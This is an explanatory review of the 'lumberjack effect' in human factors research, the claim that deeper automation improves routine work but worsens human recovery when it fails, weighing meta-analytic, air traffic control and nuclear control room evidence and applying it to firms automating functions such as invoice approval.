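# The lumberjack effect: routine gains and failure costs when organizations automate whole functions

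## What the lumberjack effect claims, and what changes when a firm automates a whole function

The lumberjack effect is a claim from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. The claim is that the more of a task a machine does, the better the task goes while the machine works, and the worse people manage when it fails and they have to take over. Researchers developed the idea for cockpits, control rooms and air traffic control. Firms now give software and AI agents whole business functions, such as payments, claims or customer service, and it is much less certain whether the same trade-off occurs there.

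### Four depths of automation

In an office that approves supplier invoices, "more" automation means that software takes over more of the steps. At the first level, software reads the amount and the supplier's name off the invoice and fetches the purchase order and the delivery note, and a clerk does the rest. At the second level, the software also compares the documents and flags mismatches, such as an invoice for 120 chairs when the warehouse received 100. At the third, it also decides whether to pay, hold or reject the invoice. At the fourth, it also sends the money, and the clerk learns of the payment from a weekly report that she may not read.

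These depths follow the four stages of automation in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000): gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can have more or less authority at each stage. The idea of graded authority goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At the stage of choosing an action, software with low authority lists the options and the clerk picks one. With more authority, it picks one and goes ahead unless she vetoes it. With full authority, it decides without her approval. At the stage of gathering information, software can show the clerk every open order from a supplier, or only the order it has matched to the invoice, which saves her time but hides the other candidates.

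The degree of automation combines how many stages the machine covers with how much authority it has at each. It is a ranking and has no unit. A system that does everything another system does, and something more, has the higher degree, but some systems can't be ranked against each other. For example, one program might match invoices to orders entirely by itself but leave every payment decision to the clerk, while another shows the clerk all the raw documents and then suggests whether to pay.

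### The tree and its fall

Christopher Wickens, who helped develop the four-stage model, explained the name in a talk for NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, subtitled "The higher the tree, the harder it falls" (Wickens, 2021). The tree's height represents the degree of automation, and its fall represents the automation failing. A higher degree of automation should improve routine performance, which is how well people and machine do the task together while the automation works. It should also worsen return-to-manual performance, which is how well people do the task when the automation fails and they must take over. Wickens added that people cope worst with the first failure because nobody expects it.

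Wickens's definition of failure includes automation that works as its engineers built it but surprises the person using it, as in the Boeing 737 Max accidents, as well as software crashes and dead batteries. In the invoice office, software that keeps paying by last year's contract has failed in this sense, even though it is still running.

A pooled analysis of 18 experiments supports both predictions on average. However, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that theories built on constrained laboratory tasks describe operators in complex real plants.

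### Why people cope badly

Part of the explanation is that people lose situation awareness, their knowledge of what the system is doing now and what it will do next. They look less at a process that a machine is handling, so they may not notice a problem. If they do notice, they may not understand it, because they made none of the recent decisions and people remember what they have done better than what they have watched. Bainbridge (1983) reports in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial process plants, that operators who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called in by an alarm has not had that time to learn the state of the process.

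Wickens reported results from 48 people with air traffic control experience that point to awareness as a cause. An aid advised them how to keep aircraft apart. After several blocks in which the aid was always right, it recommended a maneuver that would have brought two aircraft into conflict. Half of the participants also had a display that showed the aircraft's altitudes in profile. This group answered questions about the traffic better, and the first piece of bad advice did them much less harm. But more automation does not always reduce awareness. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) compared several levels of automation in a simulated control task. Awareness was higher where the machine made the decisions.

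Complacency, the next mechanism, means checking a machine less when it has been reliable so far. The word misleadingly suggests laziness. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found complacency where people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. A clerk who has to answer the phone and close the month's accounts will look least at the automated work that has never gone wrong. Telling her to concentrate does little good. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. Some plants required operators to keep a written log so that they would stay alert, but she pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they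 are.

AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks and sometimes stop to ask for permission, bring back the same difficulty. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who click through one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Skill erosion is the loss of the ability to do a task through lack of practice. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* gives the example of an operator who has to move a plant from one steady level to another. An experienced operator makes few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to the new level, while an inexperienced operator's output swings back and forth around the target. This sense of timing fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching screens may have become a beginner again. Knowledge fades too, because people easily recall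 only what they recall often. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025), a paper on AI tools for designers, warns that reliable automation can mask operators' weak performance and give everyone a false sense of security.

The mechanisms act at different speeds, which affects what researchers can show in a laboratory. People lose awareness within minutes of looking away, and they check less after hours or weeks of faultless running. Their skills probably take months or years to fade. Volunteers who train for an afternoon can lose awareness and become complacent, but they have hardly any time to lose skills. Experiments of that length therefore provide the least evidence about skill loss, which is the mechanism that should worry a firm that automated its invoices five years ago.

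### Bainbridge's argument

From these observations, Bainbridge argued that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates whatever he can and leaves them the tasks he could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are an arbitrary collection, and he may have given little thought to supporting them. Operators also have to watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong. The process then needs unusual actions, so the operator should be more skilled than average and have a lighter workload. But automation has removed the daily work that kept the operator skilled.

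Monitoring an automated system is also hard to do well. A machine is given the job because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so no person can check its decisions as they happen. An operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and Bainbridge called this an impossible task. Also in 1983, the National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* noted that automation was creating more and more jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

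Something similar happens in an invoice office. At the highest level of automation, the clerk sees only the cases the software could not settle, such as a disputed delivery, a foreign supplier, or an unmatched credit note. She no longer sees the hundreds of plain invoices from which she used to learn what a normal one looks like.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training people. This conflicts with the usual business case for automation. She suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. She also suggested automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. She acknowledged that simulators cannot reproduce faults no one has thought of. She based her argument on examples and other people's studies, and her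 paper contains no experiment comparing degrees of automation.

### How often, how costly, how well handled

A highly automated office may still do as well or better over a year, depending on how often the automation fails, how much each failure costs and how well people recover. Arguments about automation often fail to separate these three factors. The yearly loss from failures is their number multiplied by their average cost. Recovery affects the average cost, because a slow or clumsy takeover makes each failure more expensive.

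The lumberjack effect can hold whether or not deeper automation saves money overall, as some invented figures show. An office with shallow automation has ten failures a year at $2,000 each, and loses $20,000. With deeper automation it has one failure a year, but the staff are out of practice and fixing it costs $12,000. That failure costs six times as much as an old one did, yet the office is $8,000 better off, before counting any savings in wages. If the one failure costs $500,000 instead, the deeper automation is a very bad bargain.

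Experiments on the effect measure recovery but not the other two quantities. In one that Wickens described, volunteers in Michigan steered a simulated NASA robot arm past obstacles by hand, with an orange line on the screen that marked the right path, or with an autopilot that followed the line for them. They practiced for several hours with automation that never erred and then did seven trials. On the seventh, the coordinates were wrong, so the line led into a table, and the warning of nearby hazards also failed. Volunteers with more automation worked faster and more accurately on the normal trials. On the seventh, the autopilot users did badly, as measured by collisions with the table and entries into a forbidden zone around the hazards. The orange line alone brought some of the benefit on the normal trials and worsened performance very little on the seventh.

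The researchers in that study set the failure rate at one trial in seven, and a collision with a simulated table does no harm. Endsley and Kaber also built the failures into their simulation and measured how people recovered. These results don't show how often a real autopilot or payment system fails, or how much harm a failure causes.

### From one operator to a firm

In the robot-arm study, the person who took over had been sitting at the controls for hours, but in a firm that person may be gone. Once software approves the invoices, managers move the clerks to other work or let them go, and their successors never learn the job. Bainbridge mentioned a worry, without offering evidence for it, that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) adds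 that people who can no longer take over depend on the technology even more than before.

Return-to-manual performance is therefore too narrow a term for a firm. A firm needs recovery capacity, meaning the people, skills, records and procedures to run a function after the automation fails. Rebuilding that capacity takes time. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026), by an economist and a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gives an example. Suppose that staff lose 10 percent of their ability in each period, and that new training takes four periods to have any effect. A firm that needs one unit of ability throughout must start with 1.372 units, since three successive losses of 10 percent bring 1.372 down to 1. Retraining people after the failure doesn't help with the decisions they must make before the training takes effect. Firms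 do have options that a lone operator lacks, such as hiring contractors, borrowing staff from another office, or not paying invoices for a day or two, although a hospital or a bank can rarely stop operating.

In a firm, a fault also affects more cases. A clerk who mistypes an account number misdirects one payment, and ten clerks make different mistakes on different days, but a wrong rule in the approval software misdirects every payment it touches until somebody stops it. The loss grows with the detection delay, the time between the start of a failure and somebody noticing it. Slides from GSAW (2013), a workshop on spacecraft ground systems, draw on the psychologist James Reason to make the general point that automation moves human error from the operator to the designer, the maintenance staff and the supervisor, and can often increase its impact. Workshop slides are weak evidence, but the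 reasoning holds for any rule that applies to every case. The firm also benefits because it can fix all later payments with one correction to the software instead of having to correct each clerk separately.

In an experiment the researcher sets the degree of automation, but in a firm a manager does. The saving appears in this year's budget, and the manager may have left by the time the failure comes. Suppliers who go unpaid had no say in the decision. Gan and Gan model an organization that decides how much to spend on keeping its people able to find errors without an automated checker. In their numerical illustration, the checker is unavailable 20 percent of the time, and an organization that bears less than 6.1 percent of the harm spends nothing. If the interruptions last longer while their overall frequency stays the same, the threshold falls to 3.4 percent.

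Making the organization bear all of the harm does not solve the problem. With the weakest checker in the illustration, such an organization catches 86.8 percent of errors while the checker works and 75.0 percent when it first fails. With the strongest checker, it catches 99.3 percent and then 21.5 percent. The better the checker, the less human skill can add on an ordinary day, and at some point practice costs more than it saves. The managers in this model foresee the loss of skill and accept it, so they are not complacent. Because the model uses assumed values, it shows that a well-informed firm could end up in this position, but not how many do. The gap also narrows fairly quickly, to 6 points within ten periods, because the organization starts rebuilding skill at once. Keeping enough skilled people to catch half of all errors during any interruption would cost the organization with the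 strongest checker about 15 percent more.

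## The meta-analysis of 18 experiments

The organization in Gan and Gan's model loses skill because the model assumes that unused skill fades. Experiments can test whether people recover worse after a machine has done more of their work. Researchers give people the same task with different degrees of automation, let the automation run well for a while, and then make it fail. Some of these experiments found the lumberjack effect, some did not, and in others people recovered best from a medium degree of automation. In 2014, four researchers pooled 18 such experiments in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. Some of the four had helped develop the idea they were testing, and they included several of their own experiments.

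### Turning experiments into ranks

The team searched databases, journals and conference proceedings from 1990 onward and asked colleagues for unpublished reports. It selected studies that compared at least two degrees of automation and measured at least one relevant outcome. The tasks included process control, air traffic control and drone control. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 studies.

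One study might time how fast people found a fault, while another scored the accuracy of their decisions. The team sorted these measures into routine performance, return-to-manual performance, workload, situation awareness, and performance on side tasks. They counted return-to-manual performance only when the automation broke down completely after a period of reliable help and people had to do the task by hand. When an aid kept running but gave wrong advice, the team took people who followed it to have lost situation awareness, so part of the awareness evidence consists of errors rather than direct tests of what people knew.

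The meta-analysis then ranked the conditions in each study by degree of automation, with manual work at rank 0. Within each of the 18 studies, every pair of systems could be ranked.

The team then ranked the results too, rather than averaging effect sizes as an ordinary meta-analysis would. An effect size expresses how large a difference is relative to the normal variation between people. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, and dropping the others would have removed many studies. Estimating effect sizes from other published statistics would have lost the order of the conditions, which the team wanted to examine. In the ranking, conditions that differed significantly got different ranks, and conditions that did not differ shared one. Finally, the team calculated Kendall's tau for each study, a number from −1 to +1 that measures how closely two rankings agree. It does not assume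 that the step from rank 1 to rank 2 is as large as the step from rank 2 to rank 3.

For example, in one of the 18 studies, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 56 engineering students looked after a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a valve leaked or stuck, the student had to diagnose the fault, order the right repair, and keep the system stable by hand during the one-minute repair. A quarter of the students always did this alone, and the others had one of three aids. The simplest aid identified the fault, the next also listed the steps to take, and the most automated also carried out those steps once the student approved. The students with aids worked one 40-minute block alone, three blocks with their aid, and a last block alone.

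Comparing the first and last blocks shows how well the students returned to manual work. Those whose aid had only diagnosed faults or recommended steps kept the oxygen level in range better at the end than at the start, as expected after hours of practice. Those whose aid had carried out the steps did slightly worse than at the start.

| What the aid did | Rank by degree of automation | Rank by recovery (3 is best) |
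|---|---|---|
| Named the fault | 1 | 2.5 |
| Also recommended steps | 2 | 2.5 |
| Also carried them out | 3 | 1 |

The two aids that tie for the best recovery share ranks 2 and 3, so each gets 2.5. To calculate tau, one checks whether the condition with more automation did better or worse in each pair of conditions. The first two aids tie, so that pair adds nothing to the score. In each of the other two pairs, the more automated aid did worse, so the score is 0 − 2 = −2. To adjust for the tie, one divides by the square root of 3 × 2, where 3 is the number of pairs that differ in automation and 2 is the number that differ in recovery. The result is −2 ÷ 2.45, or −0.816, which matches the published table.

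The calculation uses only the order of the conditions, so the result would have been the same whether the third group had lost control of the oxygen for ten seconds more or ten minutes more. A study with two conditions can only score −1, 0 or +1, so a single significant difference, however small, gives the most extreme value possible. If a small study fails to detect a real difference, the result counts as a tie and pulls the average toward zero. Every study has the same weight, regardless of its size.

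### The averages and how firm they are

The team averaged the tau values across studies for each outcome.

| Outcome as automation increases | Studies | Average tau | Direction in the single studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 12 better, 3 no trend, 1 worse |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 | 5 worse, 3 no trend, 1 better |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 6 lower, 4 no trend, 2 higher |
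| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 lower, 4 no trend, 2 higher |

In a study without ties, a tau of −0.34 would mean that the more automated condition did worse in about 67 of 100 pairs and better in 33, not that it did 34% worse.

The evidence for routine gains is strong because it comes from the most studies, nearly all of them agree, and the average effect is very unlikely to be due to chance. This is also the least surprising result, since organizations install automation to improve work or lighten it. The gains on side tasks were less clear. More automation went with better performance on them in three of eight studies and made no difference in the other five.

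The evidence on recovery is much thinner. Only nine of the 18 studies measured it in the required form. For those nine, the team used a one-tailed test, which checks only whether the average is below zero. The test statistic of −2.18 gives a p-value of 0.031, which is under the usual 5 percent limit. A two-tailed test, which allows for both directions, gives about 0.06, which is over it. A one-tailed test is defensible when theory clearly predicts the direction, as it does here. But recovery improved with automation in one of the nine studies, so an effect in the other direction is not absurd.

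The result also depends on a few experiments. Leaving out any one of the three studies with the most negative values raises even the one-tailed p-value above 0.05. This is not unusual with only nine studies, and it doesn't mean the effect is absent, but one more null result could have changed the main finding.

The results for workload and awareness are weaker still. The published table gives a p-value of 0.056 for workload, but its test statistic, −1.28 for 12 studies, corresponds to a one-tailed p-value of about 0.11. The one-tailed p-value for awareness is almost exactly 0.05. Awareness rose with automation in two studies, one of which is *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*.

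The team tested whether factors such as participants' expertise, the number of tasks they had at once, and display design strengthened or weakened the trade-off. None made a detectable difference. This is weak evidence that expertise doesn't matter, because only three of the 18 studies used experts, and so few studies are unlikely to reveal even a large difference. Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about laboratory tasks are separate from these statistics.

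### The boundary between analysing and choosing

The team's most influential suggestion is that people become much more vulnerable to automation failure once the machine takes over some or all of the choice of action. It rests on six studies that compared automation which only gathers or analyses information with automation that also chooses or carries out actions. In these six, average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return-to-manual performance. The team attributed the greater vulnerability to people's better memory for choices they have made themselves.

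If this is right, it is useful to anyone who designs jobs. Invoice software could do everything up to flagging mismatches without much weakening the clerk's ability to take over. The danger would begin when the software started to propose which invoices to pay.

However, a value of −0.90 suggests far more evidence than there is. Only two of the six studies measured how people did after a breakdown. One is the life-support experiment, with its −0.816. The other scored −1, and the average of the two is −0.908. The remaining four studies contribute nothing to the figure. (The routine figure is harder to trace, since the six values in the table average about +0.74 and not +0.68, but on either number the benefit is larger than in the full set.)

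The experiment that scored −1 came from the same Berlin laboratory and used the same simulated life-support system. Half of its 32 students used an aid that diagnosed faults, and half used one that also carried out the repair steps. With only two aids to compare, −1 was the only possible negative score. Every student worked one session by day and one between four and eight in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. Students who had used the more automated aid had considerably more trouble returning to manual work at night than by day, while students who had used the diagnosing aid did not. This is a real problem, and night shifts are common in control rooms and hospitals, but the experiment found it in people who were sleep-deprived.

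The two experiments also show no drop at the boundary between analysing and choosing. In the life-support study, the aid that recommended steps falls on the risky side of that boundary, yet its users recovered as well as those whose aid only named the fault. Signs of a recovery problem appeared when the aid also carried out the steps, but Manzey and colleagues called them weak and found them only in how steadily students kept the oxygen level. The students diagnosed faults by hand as well as before. The night experiment had no aid that recommended steps and left the student to carry them out. As far as these two studies can locate a drop, it comes between choosing an action and doing it.

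Experiments with wrong advice support the team's version, though they did not count toward the −0.90. Manzey and colleagues summarize two of them. In one, pilots dealt with ice on the aircraft using an aid that identified the type of icing or one that also recommended what to do. Both aids helped when right and did harm when wrong, and the harm was greater with recommendations. In the other, people made military command decisions, and their accuracy suffered most when the aid recommended a single best option and that option was wrong.

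Even here the pattern is not uniform. Near the end of the life-support experiment, each aid gave one wrong diagnosis. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 accepted it, whereas 13 of the 14 students working alone identified the same fault correctly. Having an aid made a large difference, but the researchers detected no effect of the degree of automation: 43 percent of students accepted the wrong diagnosis from the simplest aid, 50 percent from the recommending one and 36 percent from the most automated one. Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, but they spent no longer than usual on the readings and apparently did not take them in.

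There is another reason to be careful at the step from analysis to choice, independent of these averages. A diagnosis is right or wrong, even if nobody knows which at the time, but a recommendation also depends on a judgment about how bad each possible mistake would be. Software that holds back doubtful invoices, for example, builds in a trade-off between angering a supplier and paying a bill twice. A clerk who weighs those mistakes differently can disagree with the software's recommendation even when both have read the documents correctly.

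The evidence supports a narrower claim than the −0.90 suggests. People probably recover worse from failures of automation that acts for them than from failures of automation that informs them, at least in the first minutes and when they are novices. The size of the difference is unknown because ranks cannot measure it. The data also don't show whether recovery gets worse when the machine starts to recommend or when it starts to act.

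### Whether a medium degree is best

Before the meta-analysis, many researchers recommended automating tasks only partway. The idea drew heavily on a 1995 experiment in which Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice by applying rules taken from human experts. When the system failed, people who had been using it took longer to make decisions than before, and those who were less aware of the situation were slower. How much awareness people lost depended on how much control they had while working with the system. The group whose system made a decision and carried it out once the person agreed lost the most. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of this loss was that people had moved from working out the answer to receiving it.

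They concluded from results like these that a medium degree of automation, which leaves people some part in the decision, offers most of the benefit with less of the harm. The meta-analysis team rejected "medium is best" as a design rule. They argued that each increase in automation, even from a low level, seems to add to the risk that people will recover poorly when it fails.

Their method can't fully support that argument. Kendall's tau detects whether recovery tends to fall as automation rises, but it can't distinguish a steady decline from a curve that stays flat and then drops at the end. The life-support study, which scored −0.816, had the flat curve with a late drop. Tau is even less informative when people recover best from a medium degree of automation and badly from very low and very high degrees. The rises and falls then cancel, and tau comes out near zero, just as it does when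 automation makes no difference. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* scored +0.025 on recovery, which looks like no effect. Yet Manzey and colleagues report that people in that experiment had trouble returning to manual control, particularly after automation that had carried out actions.

The two sides differ less on practical advice than they seem to. The meta-analysis team advised that where recovering from failures matters a great deal, people should keep at least some part in choosing and carrying out actions, which is close to what the advocates of medium automation had wanted. The team had a fair reason to drop the word "medium", since it gives a designer very little guidance. It could describe automating half the invoices and leaving the rest to a clerk, or having software prepare every payment and asking the clerk to press the button. The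 second arrangement is the kind that did the most harm in the navigation experiment.

### Later tests in simulated air traffic control

Eleven years after the meta-analysis, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reported a much larger comparison of two degrees of automation. In the experiment, 204 students at the University of Western Australia managed a simulated sector of airspace. Their main job was to spot pairs of aircraft that would come too close and change the altitude of one. For half of the students, the software solved these conflicts itself by moving one aircraft up 1,000 feet. For the other half, it highlighted every pair flying at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student had to judge which ones needed action, since some would pass each other safely.

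Each student worked through three half-hour scenarios with a total of 30 conflicts. The automation handled 24 correctly and missed six. When it missed one, the higher degree of automation failed to move an aircraft and the lower degree failed to highlight the conflicting pair, so the student had to notice the conflict without help.

Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer on average to resolve the missed conflicts, a moderate difference equal to a little under half the typical spread between people (d = 0.46). The share of conflicts they resolved in time was not significantly lower (p = 0.14). The experiment therefore supports the lumberjack effect for speed but leaves it open for accuracy. Whether a 12-second delay matters depends on the time available, which may be short when two aircraft are in conflict but is ample when an invoice is unpaid.

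The other half of the prediction received about as much support. Students with the lower degree of automation raised more false alarms, which favors the higher degree. They also tended to report more workload, but the difference was not significant. The researchers did not measure situation awareness or how well students detected conflicts while the automation worked, so they could not check whether lost awareness slowed recovery. The study compared a highlighter with a program that acted and tested nothing in between that only recommended actions, so its results do not help settle the dispute over the boundary.

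Griffiths and colleagues asked the students every three minutes how tired and how busy they felt. When students reported more fatigue or workload than usual for them, they resolved fewer of the conflicts that the automation had missed. Tired people also recovered worse in the Berlin night experiment. But in Berlin, lack of sleep hurt the users of the more automated aid, whereas here the effect did not differ reliably between the two degrees of automation. The researchers also warned that they did not replicate several links between people's states and their recovery that they had found in an earlier experiment of the same design.

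The software failed every 15 minutes on average in this experiment, far more often than most real systems do, so students had good reason to expect failures. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey and colleagues had already found that a failure affects how people use an aid more than a run of correct results does. People who have just seen the software miss a conflict are likely to watch more closely for the next one, which would shrink any difference between the groups.

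Another 2025 experiment, also in simulated air traffic control, removed this problem by letting the automation fail only once. Its 192 participants had the highlighting software, the software that solved conflicts by itself, or both. For participants who had both, either the conflict-solving software failed alone or both failed at once.

Highlighting helped as long as it worked. When the problem-solving software missed a conflict but the highlighter still marked it, people noticed it 23.6 seconds sooner than those who had only the problem-solving software, and the share who missed the conflict altogether was 8 percentage points lower. When both failed, the share of misses was 15 points higher than with the problem-solving software alone. People who had only the highlighter did worst when it failed. Their share of misses was 42 points higher than that of people whose software had been solving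 conflicts for them.

The group with the lower degree of automation recovered much worse, which is the reverse of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The researchers think people had come to rely on the highlighting to direct their attention, so they did not look closely at aircraft pairs without a highlight, although judging conflicts was still entirely their job. Griffiths and colleagues found no such collapse with very similar highlighting, probably because their students had seen it fail several times, though the two experiments also differ in other ways.

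Incorrect advice can mislead people much as a missing highlight does. *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) reports that, in another air traffic control task, people detected conflicts more accurately with a correct aid than with no aid, but made more errors with an incorrect aid than with no aid. The experiment compared having an aid with having none, so it does not show how these effects vary with the degree of automation.

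The single-failure experiment gives firms reason to doubt that keeping people in charge of decisions is enough protection. Suppose the invoice software only flags mismatches and the clerk decides on every payment. This usually ranks as a low degree of automation, and she gets steady practice in deciding. But if she has learned to open only the flagged invoices, she will approve a fraudulent one that the software failed to flag. The firm would do better to have her check a random sample of unflagged invoices every week to find out what the flags miss.

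## The nuclear control room study that found no trade-off

Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology doubted that results from student volunteers apply to professionals running a complex plant. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they looked separately at the four pooled studies whose participants were not students. Only the one with airline pilots showed better routine performance with more automation. None showed worse recovery or lower awareness, although not all measured both.

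Small samples explain part of this. Endsley later noted that one of the four studies had six participants and another had three at each level of automation, and that results in both trended in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts. The ranking method ignores such trends, so researchers knew very little about professionals.

### Eight crews and a stuck valve

Jamieson and Skraaning already had data that could help, from a 2002 experiment at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. The laboratory belongs to IFE, Skraaning's institute, and professional crews operate simulated nuclear plants there while experimenters control events and watch from a gallery. The experiment used a computerized procedure system, software that takes operators through the steps of a plant procedure. Eight crews of three licensed operators worked with the system at four settings, one manual and three with increasing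 automation.

Each session began with a routine test of about 30 minutes on the plant's pressure relief system. The crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves and checked that every relief valve closed again. One pilot valve failed, and its relief valve stuck open. The procedure system could not continue because the plant did not meet the conditions for the next step. The right response was to shut a block valve coupled to the stuck one. Later, a disturbance such as a leak or pump failure activated the relief system, and then an automatic reactor shutdown activated it again. Each time, the crew had to shut the block valve quickly to keep the plant from cooling too fast and losing coolant. The sessions used four variants of this scenario, with different valves and disturbances.

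In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019, in print 2020), Jamieson and Skraaning found that the degree of automation had no effect on crews' workload, how quickly they responded to the failure, or how well they handled it. Situation awareness rose with each step up in automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. This trend accounted for 30 percent of the variation in awareness scores (p = 0.01).

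However, with more automation, the operators rated their cooperation with the software as worse and reported more trouble from being "out of the loop", the researchers' term for losing touch with a process that a machine controls. In Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, the effect on cooperation ratings is the largest in the experiment. The two researchers gave more weight to the crews' performance than to their opinions, and concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

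### The five objections

In 2020, Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied with five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). Three of the four had also worked on the meta-analysis.

Wickens and colleagues objected mainly that a valve had failed and the software had not. The lumberjack effect concerns an aid that stops working or gives wrong advice, such as suggesting a wrong step. They thought it plausible that a more automated aid that keeps working would do no harm when something else fails, and might even help. If so, the finding that failure handling did not vary with automation is no evidence against the lumberjack effect. But the procedure system could not get past the stuck valve, and the crew had to work out how to proceed. If more automation had left operators with a poorer grasp of the test, the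 highly automated crews should have been slower to understand why the procedure had stopped, and there was no sign of this in the experiment. The experiment did test recovery from one kind of problem, though not from the complete breakdown that the meta-analysis required.

Jamieson and Skraaning also stated that their experiment did not measure routine performance, so it cannot show whether the higher settings helped crews when everything worked. If those settings helped little, there is less reason to expect them to do harm in a failure. Still, the prediction about recovery can be wrong whether or not crews gained in routine operation.

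A related 2002 experiment on a simulator belonging to the French utility EDF did measure routine work. Automated procedures made that work more efficient, and the degree of automation had no effect on failure handling, awareness or workload. This suggests no trade-off, but the participants were mostly engineers rather than licensed operators, worked alone, and could ignore the procedure system. The test statistics also imply that there were very few participants.

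The result on awareness depends on an unusual questionnaire. After each session, operators rated how important eight of the plant's process parameters had been, and the researchers checked whether their ratings agreed with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues replied that an operator can know that a valve's state matters without knowing whether the valve is open or closed. They also thought that the questionnaire partly measured general knowledge of the plant. General knowledge can't easily explain the result, because the same crews worked at all four automation settings. Their first criticism is much stronger. Endsley added that operators answered at the end, when they might already have worked out what had happened. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the stuck valve caused trouble throughout the session, so operators did not have to recall one brief event. Even so, a rating given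 at the end cannot show what an operator knew when the valve stuck.

The two researchers fairly objected in return that the meta-analysis had counted people's mistakes when given wrong advice as evidence of lost awareness, which is hardly a more direct measure than theirs.

Wickens and colleagues also suspected that eight crews were too few to reveal a difference in failure handling. In their response, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning kept their skeptical conclusion and added equivalent data from two more test scenarios in the same series of experiments. Response time and task performance still did not vary reliably with automation (p = 0.78 and p = 0.70). They put the power of this larger analysis, its chance of detecting a real effect, at 94 percent. That figure depends on the effect size they assumed, and the analysis could still have missed a small effect.

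People find the first failure hardest to handle, but each crew met a stuck valve in all four sessions, so only eight of the 32 sessions were a crew's first encounter with the problem, or about two for each setting. More data of the same kind would not remove this additional limit. The researchers assigned the order at random, which keeps practice from favoring one setting but doesn't produce more first encounters. They did report that crews had not simply learned the solution, since some found the block valve early, some late, and some never solved the scenario.

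Finally, Wickens and colleagues argued that the operators' ratings deserved more weight because the rating questions were the most relevant to the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that unfamiliar software, a dislike of automation, or a wish to please the experimenters could produce the same ratings. They also noted that the lumberjack model makes no predictions about how people feel about working with automation. That is true, but the workload evidence in the meta-analysis also consists of people's own ratings. The ratings are best read as a warning from people who know the job. Licensed operators felt less in touch with the plant as the software did more, although they still coped in these sessions.

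Wickens and colleagues called it an open question whether the effect holds in control rooms and asked for more experiments like this one. The Halden results make it less likely that automation greatly impairs trained crews facing a fault outside the software. The results provide much less evidence about what the same crews would do if the software gave them a wrong step.

### Ranking the automation in a working plant

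Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that anyone can rank degrees of automation in a real plant. Their 2018 slides describe a 1998 experiment in which two process experts and a nuclear engineer classified six realistic scenarios as having high or low automation. Years later, Jamieson and Skraaning tried to verify those judgments from records of what the plant's automatic devices had done. They used several formulas, such as the number or duration of automatic actions minus that of manual ones. The results conflicted with each other and with the experts' judgments, and the two researchers could have justified almost any ranking by choosing the right formula.

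Airlines had a similar experience. *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* quotes a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that wrote policies around fixed levels of automation. Several later dropped these policies because pilots select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately, in many combinations that can't be ranked from least to most automated. The Halden procedure system avoided this problem because it was one program with four settings. But in a payments department with six programs from different vendors, a manager could not easily say whether this year's arrangement is more automated than last year's.

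### What counts as a failure

Four years after the first exchange, Skraaning and Jamieson argued in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that researchers define automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly. In the narrow sense, automation fails when it suddenly stops doing its job for no apparent reason, as when conflict-detection software misses a pair of aircraft. Experiments typically stage this kind of failure.

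Aviation accidents often happen without an automation failure in the narrow sense. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) gives the two Boeing 737 Max crashes as an example. A faulty sensor sent wrong data to a flight control system, which repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots could not keep the aircraft from diving, though the system was doing what its designers intended. Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a classification that includes such cases.

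| Class of failure | What goes wrong | Example in an invoice office |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | The automation itself has a programming error, broken hardware or no power | The approval program crashes |
| Systemic | The automation works as designed but acts on bad data, hides a fault elsewhere or conflicts with another system | The program matches invoices against an outdated list of deliveries |
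| Human-automation interaction breakdown | The design misleads people, hides what the automation is doing or blocks them from acting | The program switches to automatic payment without telling the clerk |

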